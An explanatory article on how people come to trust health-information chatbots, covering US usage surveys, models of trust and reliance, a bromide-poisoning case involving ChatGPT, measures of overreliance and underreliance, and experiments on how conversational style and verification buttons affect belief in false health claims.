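# How users come to trust a health-information chatbot, and when that trust becomes inappropriate reliance

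## What a health-information chatbot is, and what it means to trust one

A health-information chatbot is a conversational program that answers the public's questions about health, in text or speech. Most now run on a large language model, a computer system trained on a very large amount of text to produce fluent writing on almost any subject. People ask them what a rash might be, whether two medicines mix, or what a blood test result means. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT a health question, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

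Few users can tell from a chatbot's answer alone whether it is right, so they often decide whether to accept it based on how much they trust the chatbot. Researchers study what produces this trust, and when it leads people to act on answers they should have rejected or to reject answers they should have acted on.

### From question to answer

The language model receives the user's question as part of a longer text. The company's standing instructions usually come first, then the earlier turns of the conversation and, in some products, parts of the user's medical record. The model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next, the program picks one and adds it to the text, and this repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which developers first have the model predict the next word across a vast collection of web pages, books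 and articles, then adjust it using examples and ratings of good and bad answers. Doctors provide some of the ratings. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians had commented on model outputs over 600,000 times.

Many chatbots also search the web before they answer. The program turns the question into search queries and copies passages from the pages it finds into the model's input. The model then writes an answer that draws on those passages, and the answer may include source links to the pages. But the model still generates the wording, and a linked page may not support the sentence beside the link.

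A chatbot produces false sentences by the same procedure as true ones, and in the same even tone. *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, a guide for doctors, lists hallucination (fluent but false output) among the risks that can lead to clinical errors. How often chatbots get health questions wrong varies a good deal with the model and the question.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude take health questions along with everything else, and some companies also offer dedicated health versions. The distinction between the two is slight. In January 2026, OpenAI gave a small group of users a separate health space inside ChatGPT, where they could connect medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI reported in July that over 70% of these users' health conversations took place outside that space, often because a health question came up in the middle of something else,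 such as planning meals. The company then let US users draw on their connected records anywhere in ChatGPT.

Search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results, so a person can read a language model's answer without choosing to consult one. Health agencies also run chatbots. In 2024, the World Health Organization released S.A.R.A.H., a prototype with an animated human face. Older agency chatbots often matched each question to a reply that staff had written in advance, which limited both the topics they could discuss and the errors they could make.

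### Who asks, and about what

The most detailed recent figures for the United States come from the Pew Research Center report *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026). Its June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and nearly all of these users gave more than one.

| Reason for using a chatbot | Share of all US adults |
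| --- | --- |
| To get health information quickly | 28% |
| To figure out what is causing symptoms | 25% |
| To get health information at little or no cost | 22% |
| To get information about treatments | 22% |
| To learn more about a doctor's diagnosis | 22% |
| To help understand lab results | 20% |
| To get information they are uncomfortable talking about | 18% |
| To help decide whether to go to a doctor | 15% |

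These are shares of everyone surveyed, including people who never use a chatbot. Among the 1,919 respondents who do use chatbots, half use them to work out the cause of symptoms, according to detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026). OpenAI described the health version of its chatbot as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but Pew's respondents, who were answering about chatbots of every kind, seem to be routinely doing something close to diagnosis.

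KFF (2026), a non-profit organisation that studies US health policy, polled 2,480 adults in May and found that 29% use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. This figure may understate how many people see AI-generated health information. In KFF's March 2026 poll, 68% of adults had looked for health information through a search engine in the past year, and 32% had used an AI tool. KFF noted that many of those who used search engines may have read AI-generated answers without looking for them.

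People evidently use and value health chatbots without being confident that they are accurate. In Pew's June survey, 47% of those who use chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% called it somewhat helpful, and the remaining 5% found it of little or no help. But "helpful" is a loose standard. In an earlier Pew survey, as Healthcare Dive reported in April 2026, only 18% rated the chatbots extremely or very accurate, while nearly half found them very convenient.

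Some users have few alternatives. About one in five AI users in KFF's March poll said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason they turned to AI, and a similar share had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, the share without a provider or an appointment was 38%.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech, "trusting a chatbot" can mean thinking well of it or following its advice. Research on trust separates the two, and much of the confusion about chatbots comes from treating them as the same.

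The most widely used account of what trust rests on comes from the study of organisations. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) proposed that people judge another party's trustworthiness by its ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain, benevolence is how much the other party seems to want to do them good, and integrity is adherence to principles they find acceptable. People also differ in their general readiness to trust, so two patients may read the same answer and judge its source the same way, but trust it to different degrees.

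The scheme applies to chatbots, though imperfectly. Ability transfers most easily, but it is specific to a domain. A user who has watched a chatbot write a good covering letter has learned little about its reliability on drug interactions. Benevolence fits less well, because it is doubtful that a language model can wish anybody well. Users may still perceive goodwill, for instance in a sympathetic phrase, or they may be thinking of the company behind the chatbot. Integrity includes candour about uncertainty, freedom from hidden advertising and care with private data.

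A person can judge a chatbot favorably on one of these counts and unfavorably on another. In KFF's March poll, 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools. Yet 41% of those who had used AI for health had uploaded test results, doctor's notes or similar material, and most of them did so despite their own concerns about privacy.

Mayer and colleagues defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review of how people work with automated machines, defined it as an attitude: the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The difference is small, but Lee and See's definition fits chatbots better. Willingness is already close to a decision to act, whereas a user may expect good answers from a chatbot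 and never act on one. Trust in a health-information chatbot is therefore the expectation that it will give good answers, despite the risk that it will not.

Trustworthiness is how far the chatbot deserves that expectation, regardless of what users believe. Opinion polls measure only trust. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for their physical health trusted it to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. This gap does not show whether the answers were reliable. It also does not show whether good experiences built the trust or people who already trusted AI were more willing to try it.

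Reliance is the behaviour of accepting an answer or acting on it, and both traditions explicitly distinguish it from trust. Mayer and Davis, restating the organisational model in a later field study, separated trust from its outcomes, which are the risks one party then takes with the other. Lee and See likewise held that trust guides reliance but does not determine it. A patient may trust a chatbot's advice to see a specialist but not go because the specialist is expensive, or may follow advice they doubt because the clinic is closed.

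People can rely on a chatbot too much or too little. Lee and See distinguished misuse of automation, relying on it where one should not, from disuse, rejecting it when it is capable. With a chatbot, overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Lee and See also warned that reliance is often a matter of degree, and with health advice it usually is. Someone who reads a chatbot's explanation of a symptom and then takes it to a doctor has relied on it a little. In KFF's March poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider.

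### Why users judge the source

Users can seldom check a chatbot's health answers by trying them, as they can with many other answers, such as code or recipes. They usually lack the training to assess the content, which is why they asked. Waiting to see what happens is unreliable, since many complaints clear up by themselves, making a useless remedy look effective, and the harm from a bad remedy may take months to appear.

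Lee and See argued that people rely on trust to decide how much to use a machine when it is too complex, or its circumstances too unpredictable, for them to understand it fully. Users of a health-information chatbot are close to this situation. A user who cannot judge an answer's claims judges its source instead, using cues such as a warm or authoritative tone, a row of links, or earlier answers that turned out well.

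In KFF's May poll, 56% of adults were at least somewhat confident that they could tell true from false health information from AI chatbots, as were 69% of those who use AI for health at least monthly. Two years earlier, in a KFF poll that asked about chatbot information in general, 56% said they were not confident. The change in wording may explain part of the reversal. These polls measure only how able people feel, and an experiment is needed to test whether they can tell true claims from false ones.

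The process can be described as a chain of steps. A cue, such as a sympathetic phrase or a source link, changes what the user expects of the chatbot. This expectation is trust, and it makes the user more or less likely to accept the answer. Acceptance leads to an outcome, which may be good or bad depending on whether the answer was right and whether it suited the user. Each step may fail to produce the next. A cue may raise trust without changing what anybody does. It may also affect behaviour directly, as when a user clicks a link and finds that the page contradicts the answer. Evidence about one step is therefore weak evidence about the next. For example, a survey showing that people like a chatbot's manner does not show that the manner leads them into error.

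### A case of bromide poisoning

One much-discussed case shows the chain in a single patient, though with gaps. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold.

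His blood tests appeared to show very high chloride, but the laboratory's standard test can register bromide, a chemically similar substance, as chloride. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, more than 200 times the top of the reference range. Bromide poisoning, known as bromism, may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early twentieth century, when bromide salts were common in over-the-counter medicines. The man recovered over a three-week stay with intravenous fluids and an antipsychotic drug, and was still well without the drug two weeks after he went home.

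As he improved, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that the literature dealt only with cutting sodium. Drawing on his study of nutrition in college, he decided to remove chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

The report clearly documents the patient's reliance on ChatGPT, through his own account, and the outcome, through his blood tests, but it contains little about how that reliance began. The physicians had no access to the conversation and wrote that they would never know with certainty what ChatGPT had answered. From the timing, they inferred that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0, both long since superseded. They could not establish what he had asked, whether the reply carried a warning, or why he considered it a good enough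 basis for eating the substance.

When the physicians themselves asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, its reply included bromide. The reply also included a remark that context matters, but it had no specific health warning and no question about why the user wanted to know, which the physicians presumed a medical professional would have asked. According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, OpenAI said at the time, in response to the case, that its safety teams were working to reduce such risks and to train its products to prompt users to seek professional advice.

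It is unclear whether the man accepted a false answer. He said he had read that chloride can be swapped with bromide, and the physicians thought the statement had probably concerned other purposes, such as cleaning. If so, it may have been true for those purposes, and his error was applying it to his diet, where it was dangerous. He already had a theory about chloride before he used the chatbot, and that theory may have influenced him as much as the answer did. A single case without a transcript cannot show how much each contributed. An experiment can show more, because the researcher supplies the chatbot's answer, knows whether it is true, can add or remove a cue, and can observe what people then do.

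## How inappropriate reliance is defined and measured

In an experiment of this kind, each answer is right or wrong and the participant accepts or rejects it, so every trial has one of four outcomes.

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Chatbot is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Researchers define the overreliance rate, P(accept | wrong), as the share of wrong answers shown that a user accepts. The underreliance rate, P(reject | right), is the share of right answers shown that the user rejects. Someone who accepts every answer has an overreliance rate of 100% and an underreliance rate of zero. Someone who decides by tossing a coin has about 50% on both.

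A study that reports only overreliance or only underreliance can mislead, because anything that makes people warier is likely to lower the first and raise the second. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 13 measured overreliance but only eight measured underreliance. Sixteen reported how many final decisions were correct, a figure that combines the two errors. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes underreliance as understudied and potentially as harmful as overreliance. This is plausible in health, because a person who ignores correct advice to go to an emergency department may come to more harm than one who follows incorrect advice to try a useless remedy.

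The table covers whether the answer is correct but not how the user applies it, so it has no cell for a correct answer that the user misapplies. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of 315 quiz conversations between students and ChatGPT, the most common outcome (21%) was that the student followed correct guidance and still reached a wrong solution. The user in the bromide case may also have misapplied a correct answer.

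### Measures that use the user's first opinion

People can agree with a chatbot without relying on it if they already believed what it says, such as that antibiotics do nothing for a cold. They can also get a question wrong without the chatbot's influence. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) counted participants as overreliant whenever both they and the AI got a question wrong. By that count, even a control group that saw no AI suggestions had a nonzero overreliance rate. The groups that saw suggestions had higher rates, and only the difference can be due to the AI.

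Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) dealt with this problem in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* by having participants answer each question alone, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. They kept only the cases in which the participant's first answer and the AI's advice differed and one of them was right. These cases give two measures:

- Relative AI reliance is how often a user who starts out wrong switches to the AI's right answer.
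- Relative self-reliance is how often a user who starts out right resists the AI's wrong answer.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, participants who had to spot fake hotel reviews switched to correct advice 30% of the time and resisted wrong advice 72% of the time. They therefore followed wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they followed correct advice. Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the participants seem to have been reluctant to change their minds at all, and hardly better at recognising wrong advice than correct advice.

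Ten of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review use these measures, which require people to give an opinion before they see the advice. But many people ask a chatbot about a symptom because they have no opinion yet. Asking them for one first may also change how they treat the chatbot's answer, since people who see advice before forming a view tend to anchor on it.

The measures also exclude every case in which the AI confirms what the user already thought. This omission is serious for health information because a chatbot may agree with a user's false belief. In a quiz experiment reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams usually adopted correct AI advice when they needed it. But when one AI had confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time.

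When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the user moves toward the chatbot's answer. If someone expects a cough to last 10 days, the chatbot says 20, and the user settles on 15, the chatbot's answer has a "weight of advice" of one half. Most chatbot answers are harder to score. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that a single reply may be partly right, users may accept one claim in it and not another, and influence builds up over many turns with no clear moment of decision. They propose also recording which sources users open, what follow-up questions they ask and, when advice takes time to have an effect, what happened to them days or weeks later. Few experiments do this. In most, participants judge a single claim, which is easy to score but only loosely resembles a conversation about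 a worrying symptom.

### Believing more, or telling true from false less well

If a friendlier chatbot leads people to accept more wrong answers, they may have become more willing to believe all its answers, right or wrong, or they may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can separate these two effects using signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people make yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty.

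The theory assumes that each answer gives the user some impression of being right. Right answers give a stronger impression on average, but some wrong answers seem more convincing than some right ones. The user accepts any answer whose impression passes a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions from right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations. A user with a d′ of zero cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

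Researchers estimate both quantities from the rates at which a user accepts right answers (H) and wrong answers (F). H is one minus the underreliance rate, and F is the overreliance rate. The function z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The user leans towards accepting answers when c is negative and towards rejecting them when c is positive. The invented figures below show why the distinction matters.

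| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| User believes more of everything | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| User tells true from false less well | 69% | 50% | 0.5 | −0.25 |

Overreliance rises from 31% to 50% in both of the lower rows. The user in the middle row also accepts more right answers, so they may end up better informed than before if the chatbot is usually right. The user in the bottom row gets no such benefit. A general warning to be careful might return the middle user to the starting point, but it would not restore the bottom user's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

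A simpler measure of discernment is the average credibility people give to true claims minus the average they give to false ones. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) recommends it for balanced sets of claims. The measure needs no assumptions about normal curves, though it can change a little when only the criterion has changed. In the middle row of the table, for example, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers narrows from 38 to 34 points, while d′ stays the same.

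*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection to ten datasets covering more than 41,000 human decisions about skin cancer, deepfakes, news headlines and other subjects. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they gave up their own correct answer in 20%. These pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and leaned towards rejecting advice. The AI systems in these studies mostly gave verdicts or probabilities, and a fluent chatbot might well make people more inclined to accept advice.

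Experiments that aim to improve reliance often change only the criterion, meaning how readily people accept advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but found no evidence that people got better at telling correct advice from incorrect. Similarly, in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples were associated with people switching to correct advice more often and resisting incorrect advice less often.

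### Two users of one chatbot

Less overreliance does not always mean better results. For example, if a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, User A, who accepts every answer, also gets 90 right. User B accepts 80 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones, then settles the other 16 questions some other way and is right on half of them. User B accepts fewer wrong answers than User A but gets only 88 questions right.

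| | User A | User B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted, out of 90 | 90 | 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Answers rejected | 0 | 16 |
| Questions settled correctly after rejection | 0 | 8 |
| Correct in the end | 90 | 88 |
| Overreliance rate | 100% | 40% |
| Underreliance rate | 0% | 11% |

User B can tell right answers from wrong ones to a useful degree (d′ of about 1.5) and overrelies far less. B still ends with two fewer correct answers, because when B rejects a right answer from a good chatbot, the fallback is much worse.

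Counting correct answers treats all errors as equal. If accepting a wrong answer instead has a weight of 20, because the user acts on it, and any other error has a weight of 1, user A's errors total 10 × 20 = 200. User B's total is 88, which is 4 × 20 for the wrong answers accepted plus 8 for the questions they got wrong after rejecting the chatbot's answer. User B now ranks above user A, and this reversal occurs whenever an accepted wrong answer has more than one and a third times the weight of any other error.

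Under the same weighting, a third user who rejected everything would get only 50 questions right but would lose only 50, less than either A or B. This result depends on the assumption that errors after a rejection do little harm. That may be true when the advice is about a doubtful supplement, but it is plainly false when the chatbot has correctly told someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. No single rate of acceptance is right for health questions in general, because the best criterion depends on how often the chatbot is right, what the user would do otherwise and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

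### When checking pays

Users can also check an answer before deciding, for instance by opening an official health page or asking a pharmacist. Checking takes time and sometimes money, and it is worth doing when

chance of error × chance that the check catches it × harm > cost of checking.

Suppose User B achieved those results by checking every answer. The chance of error was 0.1, the checks caught 6 of the 10 errors, and each accepted error would have done 20 units of harm, so under the rule a check is worth 0.1 × 0.6 × 20 = 1.2 per answer. The true benefit over User A was slightly smaller, 1.12 per answer, because B also rejected some right answers after checking them and did not always find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. A fuller version of the rule would subtract these losses. If the chatbot were wrong only once in 100 answers, the same check would be worth 0.12, and a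 user with many minor questions could sensibly skip it. A question about a drug dose could still be worth checking, because an error would do much more harm.

The chance of catching an error depends heavily on the question. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to check. Its example is a maze, where finding a way through takes a long search, but anyone can see whether a path the AI has drawn crosses a wall. Some health answers are almost as easy to check, such as the recommended age for a vaccine, which a user can look up in an official schedule in a minute. It is much harder to check whether tiredness comes from a thyroid problem or poor sleep, because a page that lists tiredness as a symptom of both won't help the user tell which is the cause.

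Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people overrely less when a right answer matters a lot to them, as with an email to a boss, than when little depends on it. But whether an answer is worth checking also depends on the chance of error, which users can only guess. Someone who trusts a chatbot to give good answers will think errors are unlikely and see little reason to check. If that trust is mistaken, they will skip checks that would have been worthwhile.

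### Accepting a wrong answer for good reasons

The reliance table classifies each decision by its outcome. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and think it a poor standard. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI in a case it gets wrong, the decision counts as overreliance, even though following the AI was clearly sensible. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate when the user follows their own judgment or the AI's, whichever they should expect to be better given what could be known at the time.

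*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's reliance level as the probability that they follow the AI when the two disagree. A person overrelies if they follow the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would, given the same information and always choosing the option with the best expected result. Overreliance on this definition is a pattern of decisions, so accepting a single error does not prove it.

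They then divide a person's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. Users A and B roughly illustrate this, counting only correct answers. A perfectly informed user would accept the AI's 90 right answers, reject its 10 wrong ones, answer half of those 10 questions correctly without the AI, and finish with 95. If that user had to accept 84 answers, as B did, they would choose 84 right ones and finish with 92. User B finished with 88, so three of the seven missing answers are reliance loss and four are discrimination loss. User A's whole shortfall of five is reliance loss, because A accepted every answer and so made no choice among them.

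Separating how often people follow an AI from which questions they follow it on can change how a study's results are interpreted. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on logical reasoning questions in which the original researchers had suspected overreliance. Participants had followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a warning to trust the AI less would have done little to help them.

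This approach suits an experiment, where the researcher sets the payoffs and knows what participants saw. It is harder to apply to a person at home with a rash, because nobody knows the payoffs precisely and the user doesn't reliably know how accurate the chatbot is on rashes. Accepting a wrong answer is easier to excuse when the user had good reason to expect a right one, and the chatbot's warm tone is not a good reason.

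### Artificial error rates

To measure overreliance, researchers need participants to see wrong answers, but a good system gives few. With 16 questions and an error rate of 10%, the average participant would see fewer than two. Researchers therefore often raise the share of wrong answers, commonly to half. Schemmer and colleagues used a system that was 86% accurate, but selected its advice so that participants saw equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Seven of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used simulated AI, which lets the researcher set any error rate.

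A 50% error rate is probably far higher than that of current chatbots on everyday health questions, and this affects what the results mean. Suppose a warning makes people 10 percentage points less likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. If 50 of 100 answers are wrong, people accept five fewer wrong answers and five fewer right ones. If 10 are wrong, they accept one fewer wrong answer and nine fewer right ones. A warning that does as much good as harm in the laboratory could therefore leave ordinary users worse informed. The error rate also changes how alarming a given level of overreliance is. About 5% of the answers that User B accepted were wrong, but this would rise to 31% if the chatbot were wrong half the time and User B accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before.

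Participants who notice how often the system fails may also become more suspicious than they would be at home. Those who do not notice may bring habits from chatbots that are usually right, and the researcher will record their level of acceptance as overreliance even though it is reasonable in daily life. Schemmer and colleagues did not tell participants how accurate the system was or give them feedback during the main task, so participants had little chance to adjust.

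In two studies without planted errors, people failed to use correct AI help at a higher rate than they were misled by incorrect help. In the study of students using ChatGPT for quizzes, students ignored a correct suggestion and got the answer wrong in 14.6% of conversations, and followed an incorrect one in about 4%. The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The rates of being misled are low partly because the AI was seldom wrong, so they do not show that people were good at spotting its errors.

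Comparing groups within an experiment can provide evidence about what affects reliance, but it cannot show how many false answers people accept in ordinary use. For example, if two groups see the same errors and only one sees source links, a difference in how many errors they accept is evidence about the effect of the links.

### Trust questionnaires and behaviour

Many studies avoid these difficulties by asking people how much they trust the AI, but the answers only weakly predict what people do. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a review of research on automated systems, found that the correlation between people's trust in a system and their dependence on it was on average "quite low". When experimenters made a system more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence.

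Some studies find a closer link between trust and reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust scale correlated at 0.425 with following the AI's advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds of trust in people using a conversational AI, and only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance.

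People also use systems they say they distrust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) were openly sceptical of AI's competence but relied on it heavily. In *Why we believe chatbots*, Jaidka and Cai (2026) cite a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries in which two thirds used AI regularly but less than half were willing to trust it. Jaidka and Cai attribute this largely to convenience. Regular use is a loose measure of reliance, though, since someone may consult a chatbot every day and check everything it produces.

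Part of the mismatch arises because a questionnaire rating given at the end of a session sums up an impression of the whole system, whereas people accept or reject one answer at a time. In the hotel review experiment, participants who saw explanations switched to correct advice 39% of the time, compared with 30% for those who did not, yet the two groups' average trust ratings were almost identical (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7). Even a questionnaire that predicted acceptance perfectly could not measure overreliance, because a person who trusts a chatbot more may accept more of its correct answers as well as more of its wrong ones.

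## How human-like style raises trust

A chatbot can give the same health advice as a bare answer, or it can also greet the user, write as "I", express sympathy and refer to something the user said earlier. Researchers call these human-like features anthropomorphic cues. Users notice them at once but can learn little from them about whether an answer is right.

Developers used to be more sparing with personal pronouns. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) notes that Apple's design guidance for its voice assistant, Siri, advised against them. In 2000, the researchers Nass and Moon listed the absence of "I" among the reasons people know that a computer is not human. Chatbots built on language models now routinely use "I".

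### Why style might matter

The oldest explanation comes from Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues, who studied how people behaved towards desktop computers in the 1990s. According to their social-response theory, people automatically apply social rules to computers, even when they know that a computer is not a person. In one experiment, participants rated the performance of a computer they had just worked with. They gave higher ratings when they entered them on that same computer than on a different one, much as people soften their criticism when they give it face to face.

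If the theory is right, a chatbot's greeting or sympathetic phrase sets off habits that people learned from dealing with each other, including the habit of believing someone who seems polite and attentive. Labeling the chatbot as an AI would do little to prevent this, because users already know it is one. But the habit may fade as a technology becomes familiar. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment and found no sign that people were still polite to the computer. Chatbots are newer than desktop computers, and using one is much more like having a conversation, so the theory may still apply to them.

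A second explanation involves the "machine heuristic", a term S. Shyam Sundar, who studies media psychology at Penn State University, uses for a snap judgement based on stereotypes of machines. People may assume that machines are accurate and objective, or that they are rigid, unfeeling and unable to judge as a person can. A human-like style might raise trust by weakening the negative stereotype, but it could also lower trust by making the chatbot seem less objective. Which effect is larger probably depends on the task. People adding up figures want precision, whereas someone describing a pain that comes and goes may also want to feel that the chatbot has understood their particular case.

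Warmth might also make relying on the chatbot seem less risky, because users may expect less harm from a source that seems to be on their side. They may then see less reason to check its answers, even if their opinion of its competence has not changed.

| Explanation | What the style changes | What an experiment should find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social response | Habits from human company come into play | Users feel that somebody is there, and trust rises although they know it is a program |
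| Weaker negative machine heuristic | The belief that machines are rigid and unfeeling | The chatbot seems less mechanical, but not necessarily more accurate |
| Lower perceived risk | The harm that users expect from a bad answer | Users see less danger in relying on the answer and check it less |

All of these could be true at once, and a single friendly sentence could work in every one of these ways.

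### A health assistant with planted errors

Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, studied whether a conversational style leads people to trust false health information. They told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, and planted false claims in its answers. One was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to Penn State's account of the study (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

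Half of the experiment's design concerned the style of the assistant, called Aida. Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the experiment, describes two versions. The more conversational one greeted participants, made small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if someone were typing. The plainer one did none of this. The researchers wrote the dialogue in advance, and each false claim stayed on the screen for about eight seconds.

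Participants who used the conversational version trusted the assistant more. They were less inclined to see it as mechanical and incapable of human judgement, and Liao and Sundar attributed the extra trust to this change. Век reports that the style did not make people see Aida as more accurate or objective, so the positive machine heuristic seems to have played no part. McVerry adds that participants found the information itself more credible when it came from the conversational version. These findings are compatible because people can find a claim more credible without thinking its source is more accurate.

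The evidence that style affects trust is stronger than the evidence for why it does. Liao and Sundar controlled which style each participant saw, but they could not control how mechanical the assistant seemed to each person. People who liked the conversational version might have rated it both less mechanical and more trustworthy, without either opinion causing the other. In an earlier conference abstract on the same 477 participants, Liao and Sundar explained the effect differently, saying that the style strengthened the "social presence heuristic". Social presence is the feeling of being with somebody, so this explanation is closer to the theory of Nass and Reeves. The same responses were therefore consistent with two of the explanations in the table.

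It is also unclear which part of the style mattered. Small talk is no evidence of competence, but remembering what a user said earlier is a small but real ability that is useful in a health conversation. Sundar emphasised that a chatbot's replies seem tailored to the user's question. If memory accounted for most of the effect, removing the small talk would do little to reduce it.

Liao and Sundar tested only false claims, so they could not show whether the conversational style made people worse at telling true claims from false ones or more willing to believe anything the assistant said.

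### The option to check

The other half of Liao and Sundar's design concerned verification, meaning checking an answer against something other than the answer itself. Participants fell into one of four conditions:

- no means of checking
- a cue that drew attention to checking but did not let them do it
- a button they had to click before they could continue
- a button they could click or ignore

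McVerry describes the cue as a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, while Век describes it as a "check this information" button that did not work. Either way, participants who saw it trusted the assistant about as much as those who had no means of checking.

People who used a working button to check the information found it less credible, and they trusted the assistant less as a result. According to the conference abstract, checking also weakened the positive machine heuristic. If so, checking does not reverse the effect of a friendly style. The style makes the assistant seem less cold, while a failed check makes it seem less accurate, so a user could find it pleasant but unreliable about cancer.

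When clicking was optional, 61 of 122 participants clicked, so the true proportion could plausibly be between about 41% and 59%. People who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, so their lower trust is weaker evidence than the result from the group that had to click. Checking was also unusually easy for both groups, because it took one click and the study had drawn their attention to it. At home, checking usually means opening another page and reading it.

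The lack of true claims limits this result too, since a button that made people doubt everything would have produced it just as well.

### A voice and the word "I"

Most experiments on style change several cues at once. *Believing Anthropomorphism* reports an experiment with 2,165 US adults that isolated two cues, speech and the pronoun "I". Participants asked a simulated chatbot 20 set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Some only read the replies, while others also heard them in a synthetic voice. The replies opened with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found" and were otherwise identical.

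Hearing the chatbot speak made it seem more human, and people who heard it rated its answers as more accurate. This effect was stronger than average for health questions and weaker for medication and career questions. The word "I" did not make the chatbot seem more human or change accuracy ratings overall. Answers introduced with "I" seemed more accurate and less risky to rely on for medication questions, but less accurate and riskier for career questions.

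The researchers suggested that a chatbot using "I" might sound like an expert when its answer is full of detail about a drug, but like someone giving an opinion when the subject is a career. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. They also noted that participants may have stopped noticing a short opening phrase repeated in every reply, whereas the voice continued throughout the answer. A chatbot that used "I" throughout its replies might have a larger effect.

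Neither cue changed how trustworthy people rated the system overall, even though people who saw the chatbot as more human also tended to rate it as more trustworthy. If seeing a chatbot as human made people trust it, the voice should have raised trust too, since it made the chatbot seem more human. Perhaps people who readily see human qualities in machines also trust them more. The same possibility is a reason for caution about Liao and Sundar's explanation, which also depends on a correlation between how people saw the assistant and how much they trusted it.

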